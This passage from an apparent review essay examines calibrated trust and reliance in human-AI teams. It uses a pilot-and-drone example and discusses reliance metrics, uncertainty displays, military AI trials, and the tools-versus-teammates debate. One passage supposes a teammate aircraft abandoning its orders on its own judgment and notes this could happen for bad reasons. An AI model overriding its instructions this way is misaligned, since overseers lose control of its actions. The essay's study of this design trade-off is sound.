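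The pilot's answer differs from the aircraft's in 28 valleys. She switches to the aircraft's answer in 12 of the 16 valleys where only the aircraft is right, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She keeps her own answer in six of the 12 where only she is right, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. Her final answers are right in 86 valleys. If she switched at random, the two rates would add up to about 100%. Hers add up to 125%, so she has some ability to tell good reports from bad ones.

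Either rate can mislead without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had mattered. But their relative self-reliance was somewhere between 1% and 25% lower than that of people who received no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice whether or not it was correct. More generally, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that people often cannot tell right advice from wrong.

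It may also be impossible to tell when the machine is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random ones, which do not. The aircraft's trouble with woods is systematic. If its errors were random, the pilot should follow either the aircraft or their own judgment, whichever was better on average.

Researchers have not agreed on names for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three ways of classifying them. If a person is wrong at first and then adopts correct advice, this counts as appropriate reliance in one scheme, correct AI reliance in another, and beneficial over-reliance in the third.

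### Relying too much, or on the wrong occasions

Many researchers define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition mixes up two problems. People may follow the machine too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions.

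The table shows how the usual definition can mislead. By that definition, the pilot's main fault seems to be overreliance, because she accepts half of the aircraft's wrong reports when she had the right answer herself but rejects only a quarter of its right ones when she was wrong. If terrain is the only clue to who is right, however, the best she can do is follow the aircraft in all 20 disagreements over open ground and keep her own answer in all eight over woods. She would then get 88 answers right and still accept six wrong reports, as many as she does now. She now follows the aircraft in only 18 of the 28 disagreements, not 20, so by this standard she relies on it slightly too little.

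Guo and colleagues measure both problems by how much they lower the score. Their baseline is the best score from always following the same party, here 84. Their benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who uses all the available information, here 88. The four-point difference is the most the pilot and the aircraft can gain by working together.

They then ask how well a rational decision-maker would do if she had to follow the machine as often as the real person did. With 18 switches, all over open ground, she would average 87.2. This splits the pilot's loss in two:

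reliance loss = (88 − 87.2) / 4 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (87.2 − 86) / 4 = 0.3

The pilot's 86 gives her half of the possible gain. She loses a fifth of the possible gain by following the aircraft too seldom and three tenths by following it in the wrong valleys.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues also found that people relied on the AI too much, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little.

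In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that always following it beat their final answers in every condition. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from knowing what the humans thought, so the experiment could not show much about teamwork.

In the last experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Scored on the same scale, their predictions were better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no, because turning an estimate into a choice discarded some of what they knew.

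The benchmark is hard to calculate for real tasks. When every case is a different text, nobody can observe how often the AI is right about texts exactly like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded outcomes as if an ideal decision-maker could have predicted them. This sets the benchmark too high and can make discrimination loss look larger than it is. They report that a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

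### Feedback and rare failures

People need to see how a machine performs before their trust can match it. Dreslin and Baweja's *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda* describes a 2019 experiment by Yu and colleagues in which 30 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of an automatic monitor whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. Their trust started below the monitor's accuracy and gradually approached it. Unlike a pilot who avoids a valley, people inspecting one glass after another have many chances to check advice against what they can see. Even so, participants eventually relied on the monitor when they should not have, which Yu and colleagues attributed to its simplicity.

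Telling people how accurate a machine is can partly replace experience with it. The systematic review mentions a 1994 study in which information about an expert system improved people's calibration but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for identifying friendly and enemy forces, people who did not know the aid's reliability trusted it less and relied on it less than people who did.

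People learn little about rare failures from experience. If an aircraft fails once in a thousand searches, about 90% of pilots will see no failure in their first hundred. If it fails once in a hundred, 37% will still see none. A pilot who has seen no failures in 100 searches therefore cannot tell which of these aircraft she has, even though one fails ten times as often.

When highly reliable automation does fail, people tend to split into two groups, one with high trust and one with low trust, so an average trust rating would describe few of them. According to the National Academies, people's general tendency to trust does not explain this split well. The split may arise because some people treat the failure as a fluke and others take it as proof that the machine is faulty, as in the earlier example of a sound or faulty aircraft.

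People who trust machines can still monitor them carefully. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant. Those who scored low detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say this needs more research.

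### Workload

A heavy workload can make reliance inappropriate even when trust is well calibrated, as when a missile warning left the pilot no time to search for herself. Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues studied this problem in a laboratory experiment with EEG in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (2024). They note that it is often unclear when people can rely on AI appropriately.

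The army aviators used automation about as often when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, so their behaviour showed almost no resolution. Their workload may have been part of the reason.

### Showing uncertainty

A machine that shows how uncertain it is should help people decide when to rely on it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Each person saw a language model's answers, half of which were wrong, and could search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted in red.

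People were no more careful when a display gave more detail. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often. Those who saw a single score or the diagram did not agree more often, but they became less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked fewer outside sources, perhaps because examining it felt like checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

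The scores themselves may have been part of the problem. To reflect what models really produce, Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers with good uncertainty scores, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The displays also differed in how they looked and how the scores were calculated, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between the groups.

Accurate scores do not guarantee better decisions either. Nalisnick and colleagues summarise a study in which people did better when the confidence scores were distorted, and another in which scores helped about equally whether or not they were calibrated. One theoretical explanation is that people have information the machine lacks. Suppose an aircraft reports 84% confidence in every valley and is right in 84% of them. If it is right in 90% of the valleys where the pilot is sure of herself but only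 60% of those where she is unsure, the score is furthest off where she needs it. To help her, the aircraft would need confidence scores calibrated separately for each level of the pilot's own confidence.

Explanations have produced similarly small benefits. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

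### Software updates

An update can make a machine more accurate but its team less accurate. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which this happened. For example, an update might make the pilot's aircraft right in 95% of wooded valleys, up from 60%, but in only 85% of open ones, down from 90%. Its overall accuracy would rise from 84% to 87%. But if the pilot kept searching the wooded valleys herself and left the open ones to the aircraft, the team's accuracy would fall from 88% to 84%.

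She could recover most of the loss by sending the aircraft everywhere, but only if she knew what had changed. She would not learn this from a message that the new version is more accurate, even though the message would be true. Good resolution makes her more vulnerable to the update, because a pilot who had always sent the aircraft everywhere would have gained three points from it.

### Evidence counted twice

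When a person and a machine have seen the same evidence, their agreement is weaker support for their conclusion than it seems. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies people who overlook this, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

Suppose the pilot has five equally strong clues about a valley. Tyre tracks and broken branches suggest a vehicle, while the lack of heat, movement and radar signals suggests there is none. She should conclude, three to two, that the valley is empty. Her aircraft has detected only the tyre tracks and reports a vehicle. If she counts this report as new evidence, the clues are tied at three each. A more capable aircraft would have detected the branches too, and counting both clues again would lead her to conclude, four to three, that there is a vehicle, which is the less likely answer on the same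 evidence.

Distrusting the aircraft a little would have protected her. If she had given its two clues less than half their proper weight, she would still have concluded that the valley was empty. Kong and colleagues show mathematically that the level of trust that makes a team most accurate depends on how much the two members' evidence overlaps. When it overlaps a great deal, a person who ignores the overlap can do better by trusting the machine less than its accuracy deserves, because the second error in effect offsets the first.

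They then applied their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight a fully rational person would have given it. In a simulation, correcting this undertrust added about 2.6 points for people working with GPT-4o and almost nothing for those with Llama. GPT-4o was more accurate alone than with a person, so calibrating people's trust would have brought the team closer to GPT-4o's own score.

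The data support the theory's claim about undertrust better than its claim about double counting. The people and the AI shared little evidence, so Kong and colleagues could not estimate precisely how much people noticed the overlap. Both AI models are also old, and people may give more weight to newer ones.

### Leaving the choice to a program

If people are bad at deciding when to rely on a machine, a program could decide for them. Nalisnick and colleagues examine two such programs. One combines the person's answer with the machine's, and the other gives each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

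Combining the answers loses information about how sure the person is. If the pilot is 95% sure of a vehicle in one valley and 55% sure in another, but only reports "vehicle", the program receives the same answer both times. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined prediction can stay calibrated for the machine's groups of cases but generally not for the person's.

Delegation keeps each member's judgement intact, but the program must still identify where each of them is more reliable. To reach 88% in the earlier example, it must distinguish open valleys from wooded ones. Identifying where each is more reliable gets harder the more expert the person is, and is impossible if she relies on something the program cannot observe. A pilot who grew up near a valley may know where people hide vehicles there, and a program without that information could send the aircraft instead of her.

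### Whether a bond can be calibrated

An estimate of reliability is calibrated when it matches the machine's success rate, but it is harder to say what a bond should match. If the pilot's bond includes a belief that her aircraft cares about her, and Ryan is right that nothing matters to a machine, that belief is overtrust. If the bond is only a readiness to forgive, nothing in the aircraft corresponds to it, but we can still ask whether the bond leads her to better decisions.

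A social bond might help trust match what a machine can do, because people sometimes give up on a machine too soon. Dreslin and Baweja describe experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which over 2,000 participants chose between forecasts from a program and from a human. The human's errors were 15% to 29% larger in one task and 90% to 97% larger in another. People still chose the human, even after seeing the program do better. Dreslin and Baweja suggest that people forgive their peers more easily, especially peers who seem to want to improve. A little of this goodwill towards the program would have led to better forecasts. Lee and See also cite research on close relationships in which trust based on a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based only on how reliably the partner behaved.

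The same goodwill can hide a real decline in reliability. Suppose the pilot's aircraft has been right in 90% of searches, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that a worn camera has reduced this to 70%. One miss should raise that chance to 25%, a second in a row to 50% and a third to 75%. She is probably right if she excuses the first miss because of their long history together, but if she excuses all three for that reason, she is letting goodwill outweigh the evidence.

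An experiment could test whether goodwill toward a machine only prevents people from overreacting to a failure or also hides the machine's decline. Researchers would let some people build up a long, friendly history with a machine and show others only its record. They would then secretly make the machine worse for half of each group, while the other half saw one isolated failure. If goodwill only prevents overreaction, people with the friendly history should excuse the isolated failure but lose trust as failures accumulate. If it also hides decline, their trust should stay about equally high in both cases.

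Looking at which failures people excuse would also help. A pilot who forgives misses over woods more readily than over open ground is allowing for a real difference in difficulty, while one who forgives both equally may only be fond of the aircraft. Researchers would also need to record how often people check the machine's work, because someone who has stopped checking cannot notice a decline. The language models trained to be warm would be a demanding test, since their errors increased along with their friendliness.

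### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measures assume that someone can eventually tell whether the machine was right. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many important decisions do not meet this condition. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in foggy mountains with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust was well calibrated, since she was right to believe what the tool said about the distance, but that does not settle whether she made a good decision.

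Benk and Sokol think calibration requires three things that decisions like the hiker's lack. The first is a known right answer, but nobody can say which path would have avoided an injury. The second is a stable standard, but an AI's advice can change what people want, and so change the standard for judging that advice. The third is a fixed problem, but the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Asking only whether to trust the tool leaves out these options.

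Decision theory distinguishes small worlds, where people can list all the possible outcomes, from large worlds, where they cannot. Checking whether a valley contains a vehicle is a small-world problem, but deciding whether the squadron should fly the mission is closer to a large-world one. Personal and moral questions raise a similar difficulty. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that they may have no single correct answer, and cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent.

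A decision theorist could reply that the hiker's problem was badly specified. Guo and colleagues' method requires researchers to state which outcomes matter and how much. If they had counted injuries as well as time, the shorter path might not have been the right answer, and following the tool would have scored badly. On this view, the example shows the need for a better measure of success, and calibration would work well once someone had chosen one.

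Benk and Sokol answer that Guo and colleagues' method takes the outcomes and their values as known, whereas in a large world people still face the difficult part, which is working out what their options are and what they want. They give the same answer to Hullman and colleagues, who found in 2025 that experiments on AI advice often leave the decision problem underspecified, and concluded that such studies can only describe behaviour, not evaluate it. Benk and Sokol accept the finding, but think the conclusion would exclude the decisions that matter most.

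The decision theorist's reply works for parts of a large decision. A commander deciding whether to fly a mission needs to know where the enemy's vehicles are, how the weather will develop and how much fuel the aircraft will use. People can check these answers later and calibrate their trust accordingly. But being right about vehicles does not qualify an aircraft to assess whether the mission is worth the risk. A commander who follows its advice on the mission because its vehicle reports have been good is making a mistake. Lee and See's terms already cover this mistake, since his trust lacks functional specificity.

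Benk and Sokol would judge the rest of the decision by its process, including how well people had set out their goals and whether they had chosen a suitable way to decide. They admit that this goes against a strong intuition, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after her injury. But judging the process would let an AI help in ways that a success rate doesn't measure, such as asking the hiker whether she had considered waiting for the fog to clear.

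## What the two accounts imply for designing teams

A squadron that buys uncrewed aircraft has to decide what features they need and how to train the pilots who will fly with them. On the reliability account, the aim is for each pilot to estimate the aircraft's reliability accurately. Designers state the aircraft's limits, display its confidence level and keep a record of its performance, and instructors let pilots experience its failures in training. On the bond account, the squadron also has to maintain a working relationship between pilot and aircraft. The two train together, and the aircraft is designed to respond to its pilot, to repair trust after errors and perhaps to speak in a human-like voice. The two sets of measures conflict when a likeable aircraft seems more capable than it is.

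### Building trust into the machine

Defence researchers have mostly taken the first approach. In *Trusted Partners*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that US military research tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and robustness, and seldom studied trust directly. In the 2020 research budget, the word "trust" appeared in only 18 of 789 items on autonomy (about 2%) and 11 of 287 on AI (about 4%). Konaev and colleagues acknowledge that this count leaves out items that used related words such as "reliability" and "explainability".

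They define trust as confidence in a system's conclusions and its ability to do its tasks, a definition that belongs to the reliability account. But they also call human-machine teaming a relationship, and they want to know what it would take for soldiers to trust machines the way they trust each other.

To state a machine's limits usefully, designers have to work out what its operator will need to know. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a convoy with some uncrewed trucks, who needs to know what such a truck will do when it meets an obstacle. The developers would have to include this in the original requirements, so that the soldier can ask "what if" questions and get answers in ordinary language. They would then have to test whether the answers are right. The pilot might ask before take-off how well her aircraft will search a half-wooded valley.

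Stated limits cover only the conditions someone has tested. If the manufacturer warns the pilot about woods and haze, she may assume the list is complete and trust the aircraft too much over snow. A system that keeps learning after delivery may also stop matching its description.

Displays can show what a machine intends and how sure it is. In US defence experiments that Konaev and colleagues describe, people worked with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied soldiers on foot. The robot showed its goal (such as returning to base), its priority (such as saving time) and how much extra fuel this would take. People understood the robot best when they could see its intentions, its reasoning and the likely outcome. Adding information about uncertainty did not increase their trust further, although other studies found that machines seemed more trustworthy when they gave such estimates. Showing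 uncertainty can also backfire. In the experiment with medical questions, some displays of uncertainty led people to check less.

When the mule made mistakes, people's trust in it fell, and the display did not reduce the drop. Konaev and colleagues suggest that reliability may therefore matter more than transparency. But trust should fall when a robot makes mistakes, so a display that kept trust high would have been worse, at least on the reliability account.

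### One faulty drone among four

A performance history gives the pilot evidence she would otherwise need many flights to collect. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which James Walliser and colleagues tested this idea. About 160 people supervised four simulated drones that identified targets automatically, and could check the images before accepting a drone's identifications. All four drones were always right for half the participants, while one drone was right only 70% of the time for the rest. Some participants in each group received information about the drones' accuracy.

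Participants who knew that one of their four drones was faulty were more accurate than those who had a faulty drone but did not know. They also checked the faulty drone's findings more often than those of the other three. Participants who did not know trusted all four drones about equally, so they could not focus their checking on the faulty one.

People who knew that one of their drones was faulty also trusted the three perfect ones less, and checked them more often, than people whose drones were all perfect. Researchers call this the system-wide trust effect. Combining performance information with scenario-based training produced the best results.

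Whether this spread of doubt is a mistake depends on what caused the fault. A scratched lens on one aircraft gives the pilot no reason to doubt the others, but a software fault is a reason to doubt any aircraft that runs the same software. A useful performance history would therefore give the number of failures and, when the engineers know it, the cause of each one.

### Practising with failures

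Knowing a system's past performance may not prepare people for a failure they have never seen. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A tactical director ordered the crews to ready their launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. According to Konaev and colleagues, investigations partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in automation. Their exercises had reinforced this trust and given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles.

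Better training would have helped with identification, but the controls also contributed to the accident. With the system in automatic mode, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. The crew needed to predict how the machine would respond to their commands as well as how often it was right.

Experience alone does not teach people to notice failures. In an experiment with 25 pilots in a flight simulator, an automatic alert warned of an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal. Every pilot shut the engine down. They also missed 55% of the other automation failures, and more experienced pilots were less likely to detect them. The missed failures are stronger evidence of overtrust than the shutdowns, since a pilot might reasonably shut down an engine even if there were only a small chance of a real fire.

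Konaev and colleagues report evidence that training makes people less complacent, because they learn how reliable the machine normally is, but also evidence that familiarity makes them rely on it too much. Practice with failures could also make people trust the machine too little. Suppose an instructor gives the pilot 20 simulated searches and makes the aircraft fail in ten. If she starts with no opinion and counts these like real searches, she will estimate its success rate at 50%, although the real aircraft succeeds far more often. She should use the simulator to learn what failures look like and how to respond, and judge how often they happen from the aircraft's real record.

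The US defence research agency DARPA planned a more gradual approach for an air combat program. Fighter instructors would monitor algorithms in simple, predictable dogfights, and the scenarios would become harder once the pilots considered the algorithms trustworthy. This ties each increase in responsibility to evidence, but success in an easy scenario is limited evidence of how the algorithms will perform in a harder one.

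### Training as a team

Supporters of the bond account would have the pilot train with her aircraft even if she already knew its record by heart. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), written for the US Army, considers the difficulties the Army might have in pairing soldiers with AI and compares the job to building a small unit. In the best units, soldiers know each other well enough to recognise a comrade in the dark by his outline and walk. The best staffs gradually learn their commander's style and needs.

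The comparison assumes something like the bond account, because cohesion comes from shared history. But much of what these soldiers and staff officers have learned is how to predict each other. A staff officer can know exactly how a commander likes his briefings without caring about him, and an AI system could learn that too.

Some evidence suggests that working together increases trust. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) summarises meta-analyses in which the length of the team relationship helped predict trust in AI, and a machine's capability for teamwork helped predict trust in both robots and AI. Neither finding shows that people who had worked with a machine for longer trusted it more accurately. In an early study of teams with unmanned vehicles, de Visser and colleagues found that trust rose with experience even though the robot made many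 mistakes.

The participants may have learned to work around those mistakes, as the pasteurisation operators did, or they may just have got used to them. Instructors could find out by asking the pilot to predict before each exercise whether the aircraft will find the vehicles. If her predictions improve, she is learning about the aircraft, but if only her confidence rises, the training is making her overtrust it.

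Joint training is also expensive to repeat every time people or machines move. On the bond account, it would need repeating because much of the pilot's goodwill towards one aircraft will not transfer to the next. Armed forces could reduce this loss by copying the old aircraft's knowledge of her habits to the new one, which they could not do with a human wingman's memories. Nobody knows whether the pilot would regard the new aircraft as her old partner after the copying.

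### Repair and human-like features

Designers have to decide what the machine should say after an error. Konaev and colleagues recommend that it explain what caused the failure and how this affects the system and the mission, and ideally how to diagnose and reduce the problem. The pilot can use this information whichever account is right. An apology matters only if trust is a social bond, and there is little evidence that apologies work by themselves. If one does work, it may restore trust in an aircraft that still has the fault.

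An armed force has safeguards besides the pilot's forgiveness. Its safety procedures determine whether a faulty system can fly again, so an aircraft could apologise to her and still stay grounded until an engineer found the cause.

De Visser and colleagues recommend repairing trust when it has fallen too low and dampening expectations when it has risen too high. An aircraft that apologised well but never lowered the pilot's expectations would only raise trust. To choose correctly between the two, it would have to detect whether the pilot trusted it too much or too little, which researchers still find difficult to measure.

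Human-like features have had mixed effects in experiments, and designers may need them less than they think. When the robotic mule was reliable, people attributed more human qualities to it and found it more likeable and intelligent. A squadron that wants pilots to like their aircraft might therefore do best to buy aircraft that find vehicles reliably.

Favourable impressions do not always lead to reliance. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put moral questions to a GPT-based adviser, which appeared either as a human-like robot or on a web page. People rated both versions highly for moral competence and trustworthiness, but they objected that the adviser could not justify its judgements and had little intention of relying on it in future.

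### Why seeing is not enough

Suppose the pilot's display accurately shows that her aircraft's report of a clear wooded valley has only a 60% chance of being right. She is too busy to search for herself, so she can only accept the report or avoid the valley. Now suppose she can also order a second pass at lower altitude, which would raise the chance of a correct report to 80%. The second design lets her respond to a low figure by getting a more reliable report.

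The National Academies quote Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw's definition of directability, under which each party can influence the others' behaviour and be influenced by them. The pilot can order another pass, for example, and the aircraft can prompt her to look at an image or to turn back. The committee wanted designers to combine directability with transparency because it thought transparency alone would not sustain trust in complex work.

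One reason is that people need different information from a transparent machine. The pilot wants to know whether the valley is clear, a mechanic wants the error log, and a commander wants to know how much fuel the squadron's aircraft have left. A good explanation also depends on what its listener already believes. If the pilot wrongly thinks that the aircraft searches by heat, she will misjudge what "no vehicle detected" means for a vehicle with a cold engine. The National Academies add that explanations are not always possible or necessary, as teams of people and animals show. Information also does not settle a conflict of goals. If the aircraft leaves for another unit, a clear explanation does not give the pilot any say in the decision.

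Responsivity is how well a machine adapts to the person and the situation. It depends on common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. A responsive aircraft might hold back a routine report while its pilot is avoiding a missile. If she has asked about tree cover twice, the aircraft might start including it in its reports.

Different people may need different measures to adjust their trust. An Army Research Laboratory study that Konaev and colleagues describe divided soldiers into four groups by personality, background and attitude to automation, and found that the groups reacted differently to automated driving. The researchers concluded that some people may not need such measures.

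The National Academies presented both ideas as research aims based on the committee's judgement, and did not show that directable or responsive machines make better teammates. Both qualities could also cause harm. In the earlier example of 100 valleys, the aircraft was right in 84 and the pilot in 80. If she overruled it whenever they disagreed, the team would be right in only 80. An aircraft that can press her to change course could also do so when it is wrong.

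Responsivity can also make a machine harder to predict. Konaev and colleagues cite Roff and Danks's argument that a system's ability to learn and adapt may undermine people's trust in it. On the reliability account, designers should keep the aircraft the same so that its record remains a good guide to its behaviour, whereas on the bond account they should let it change to suit the pilot. A compromise would be to let it adapt the timing and form of its reports, but keep the software that recognises vehicles fixed until engineers have tested a new version.

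### Who depends on whom for what

Johnson and Bradshaw use interdependence analysis to work out where a team needs directability. An analyst divides the work into small parts and judges whether each team member could do each part alone, do it but not reliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. The analyst then asks whether another member's help is required or merely useful, and what the members would have to observe, predict or direct for that help to work.

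For the pilot's task, with the aircraft doing the work where it can, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Part of the task | The aircraft alone | The pilot's help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search open ground | Right in 90% of valleys | Seldom worth her time | She can see when the search is finished |
| Search woods | Right in 60% of valleys | Makes the search more reliable | It marks doubtful images, and she can order another pass |
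| Keep enough fuel to return | Can do it | Not needed | She can predict when it will turn back |
| Choose which valley to search first | Can suggest an order | Required, because she knows the mission's priorities | She can change the order during the flight |
| Decide whether to fly through | Cannot do it | She does it, using its report | It can warn her after she has decided |

Dividing the work this finely gives the team more options. In the earlier example, the team was right in 88% of valleys when the aircraft searched the open ones and the pilot searched the wooded ones. Suppose instead that the aircraft searches them all and sends the pilot its doubtful images from the woods, and that with her help it is right in 85% of wooded valleys. The team would then be right in 89% of all valleys (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85), and she would check a few images instead of searching whole valleys.

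If she has no time even for the images, the aircraft can carry on alone with less reliable results, because her help with the woods is useful but not required. But if the choice of the first valley depends on her and the enemy jams the data link, the search cannot start, so the designers might let her leave instructions in advance.

Drake (2022) applied this kind of analysis to a similar mission and produced system requirements and a conceptual design. In that mission, a crewed vertical-takeoff aircraft launches a drone to find targets, with support from a ground control station. The ground station makes the analysis harder, because its operators and the aircraft's crew could each assume that the other is watching the drone.

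Designers can use the method without deciding what trust is. It helps them ask more precise questions about trust, since a pilot may trust her aircraft to manage its fuel but not to search a wood. Its main gap is that it covers what each member can do but gives little information about what a member will do when goals conflict. Designers would need strain tests to find that out.

### Tools or teammates

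The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should build powerful tools under human control rather than present machines as teammates. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that computers are not people and that designers who imitate human partners neglect what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or using sensors that no person has. He also worries that treating machines as teammates makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

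Shneiderman argues that good design can give people a lot of control over a highly automated machine without reducing the automation. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it.

Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that AI needs "teaming intelligence", which they describe more as a way of deciding which capabilities to build, and how, than as a new capability. They observe that excitement about AI comes largely from demonstrations in areas new to machines, such as self-driving cars and the program Watson's victory over human opponents. Winning against people does not necessarily mean that a machine will work well with them.

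The two sides agree on much of how the pilot's aircraft should work, including that she should be able to see what it is doing and redirect it. They differ more over what it should do on its own initiative. Suppose the data link fails while she is approaching a valley where the aircraft has just spotted a vehicle. An aircraft that only follows orders would complete its search as planned. One designed as a teammate might break off the search and fly across her path to warn her. The warning could save her life, but an aircraft allowed to abandon its orders might also do so for a bad reason.

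Supporters of Shneiderman's view could build the warning into the tool as a fixed rule for lost links. This works if the designers anticipated the situation, so the case for teaming is stronger where they cannot anticipate it. McGrath and colleagues expect human-AI teaming to be most useful in complex, changing or ambiguous work in which people still do some parts better than machines.

Shneiderman's worry about responsibility applies to the label "teammate" as well as the design. Under the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, people are responsible for how AI systems turn out, so calling the aircraft a teammate does not change who is formally responsible, but it might lead a pilot to feel less responsible. The label may also have little benefit, since a shared identity had little effect by itself in the 1996 computer experiment or in You and Robert's study of Lego robots.

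### Trials and arguments in the armed forces

The US Air Force tested AI planning tools in 2025 in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the third round, seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators, according to an Air Force news release on the military media service DVIDS. The tools suggested courses of action, such as how a bomber could reach a target and what support it would need.

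Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said the AI systems produced plans in under a minute and were up to 90% faster than traditional methods. He said 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. These are an official's early figures for his own program, and they compare the best machine with typical human performance. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a cut from 19 minutes to under one would be about 95%.

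Checking the plans would use up some of the time saved. If an operator needed five minutes to check a plan that took one minute to produce, the whole process would take six minutes rather than one, which is still about a third of the original 19. If she skipped the check, she would accept about three bad plans in every hundred even from the best system.

The release presents growing trust as a success. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the AI more when some of its suggestions were "about 80% solutions" she could build on. This fits the reliability account, and her trust sounds measured, since she treated the plans as a starting point. But a general rise in trust is good only if operators can also tell which plans to reject. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (invented outputs). Even if it had examined 100 plans,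 the team would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none at a hallucination rate of 3%.

In a British trial in October 2025, researchers studied how values, rather than success, affected medics' willingness to delegate. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the work, in which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and DARPA studied which casualties medics would treat first when there was no correct answer. Researchers first used desktop and virtual-reality exercises to record each medic's priorities, such as whether they would treat an attacker before a victim, or favour someone from a similar military background when injuries were comparable. They then showed the medics decisions supposedly made by another medic and asked whether they would delegate to that medic. The decisions were actually made by an AI that either shared their priorities or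 did not. The medics learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

The trial is based on the assumption that trust can depend on shared principles, which Mayer and colleagues call integrity. The trial is closer to the bond account than the planning experiments are, but it involves no goodwill and hardly any shared history. A supporter of the reliability account could say that the medics were estimating how often the other "medic" would decide as they would.

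Hiding the AI kept the medics' opinions of machines from influencing their answers, so Dstl could isolate the effect of shared priorities. It also means the trial cannot show whether medics would delegate to a system they knew was an AI. They might refuse even if it shared all their priorities. Matching an AI to its user is also risky, because a medic who unfairly favours his own side may be most willing to delegate to an AI that does the same.

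By September 2026, the US Air Force's debate had moved on to machines that act within seconds. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports on a conference panel about defence against drones. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, said that operators with so little time must be able to trust their systems. He argued that they could trust directed-energy weapons to stop drones cheaply and with little collateral damage, which he called "physics fact". He has a commercial interest in the question, and his argument concerns whether the weapon works. The Patriot system worked in that sense in 2003, but it had misidentified its target.

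Hiatt expects people to begin "in the loop" and eventually to start the process and then stay outside it. An operator outside the loop can no longer direct each decision, so her trust must depend on tests that other people did earlier and on the limits they set. It therefore becomes partly trust in an organisation.

Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents. Permissions can limit the damage from misplaced trust, since an agent that lacks permission to fire cannot do so however much its operator trusts it. According to Defense News, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and drone wingmen. Both accounts support this view, but they differ over whether pilots would mainly learn what the drones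 can do or get used to working with them.

### Two kinds of teaming in civil aviation

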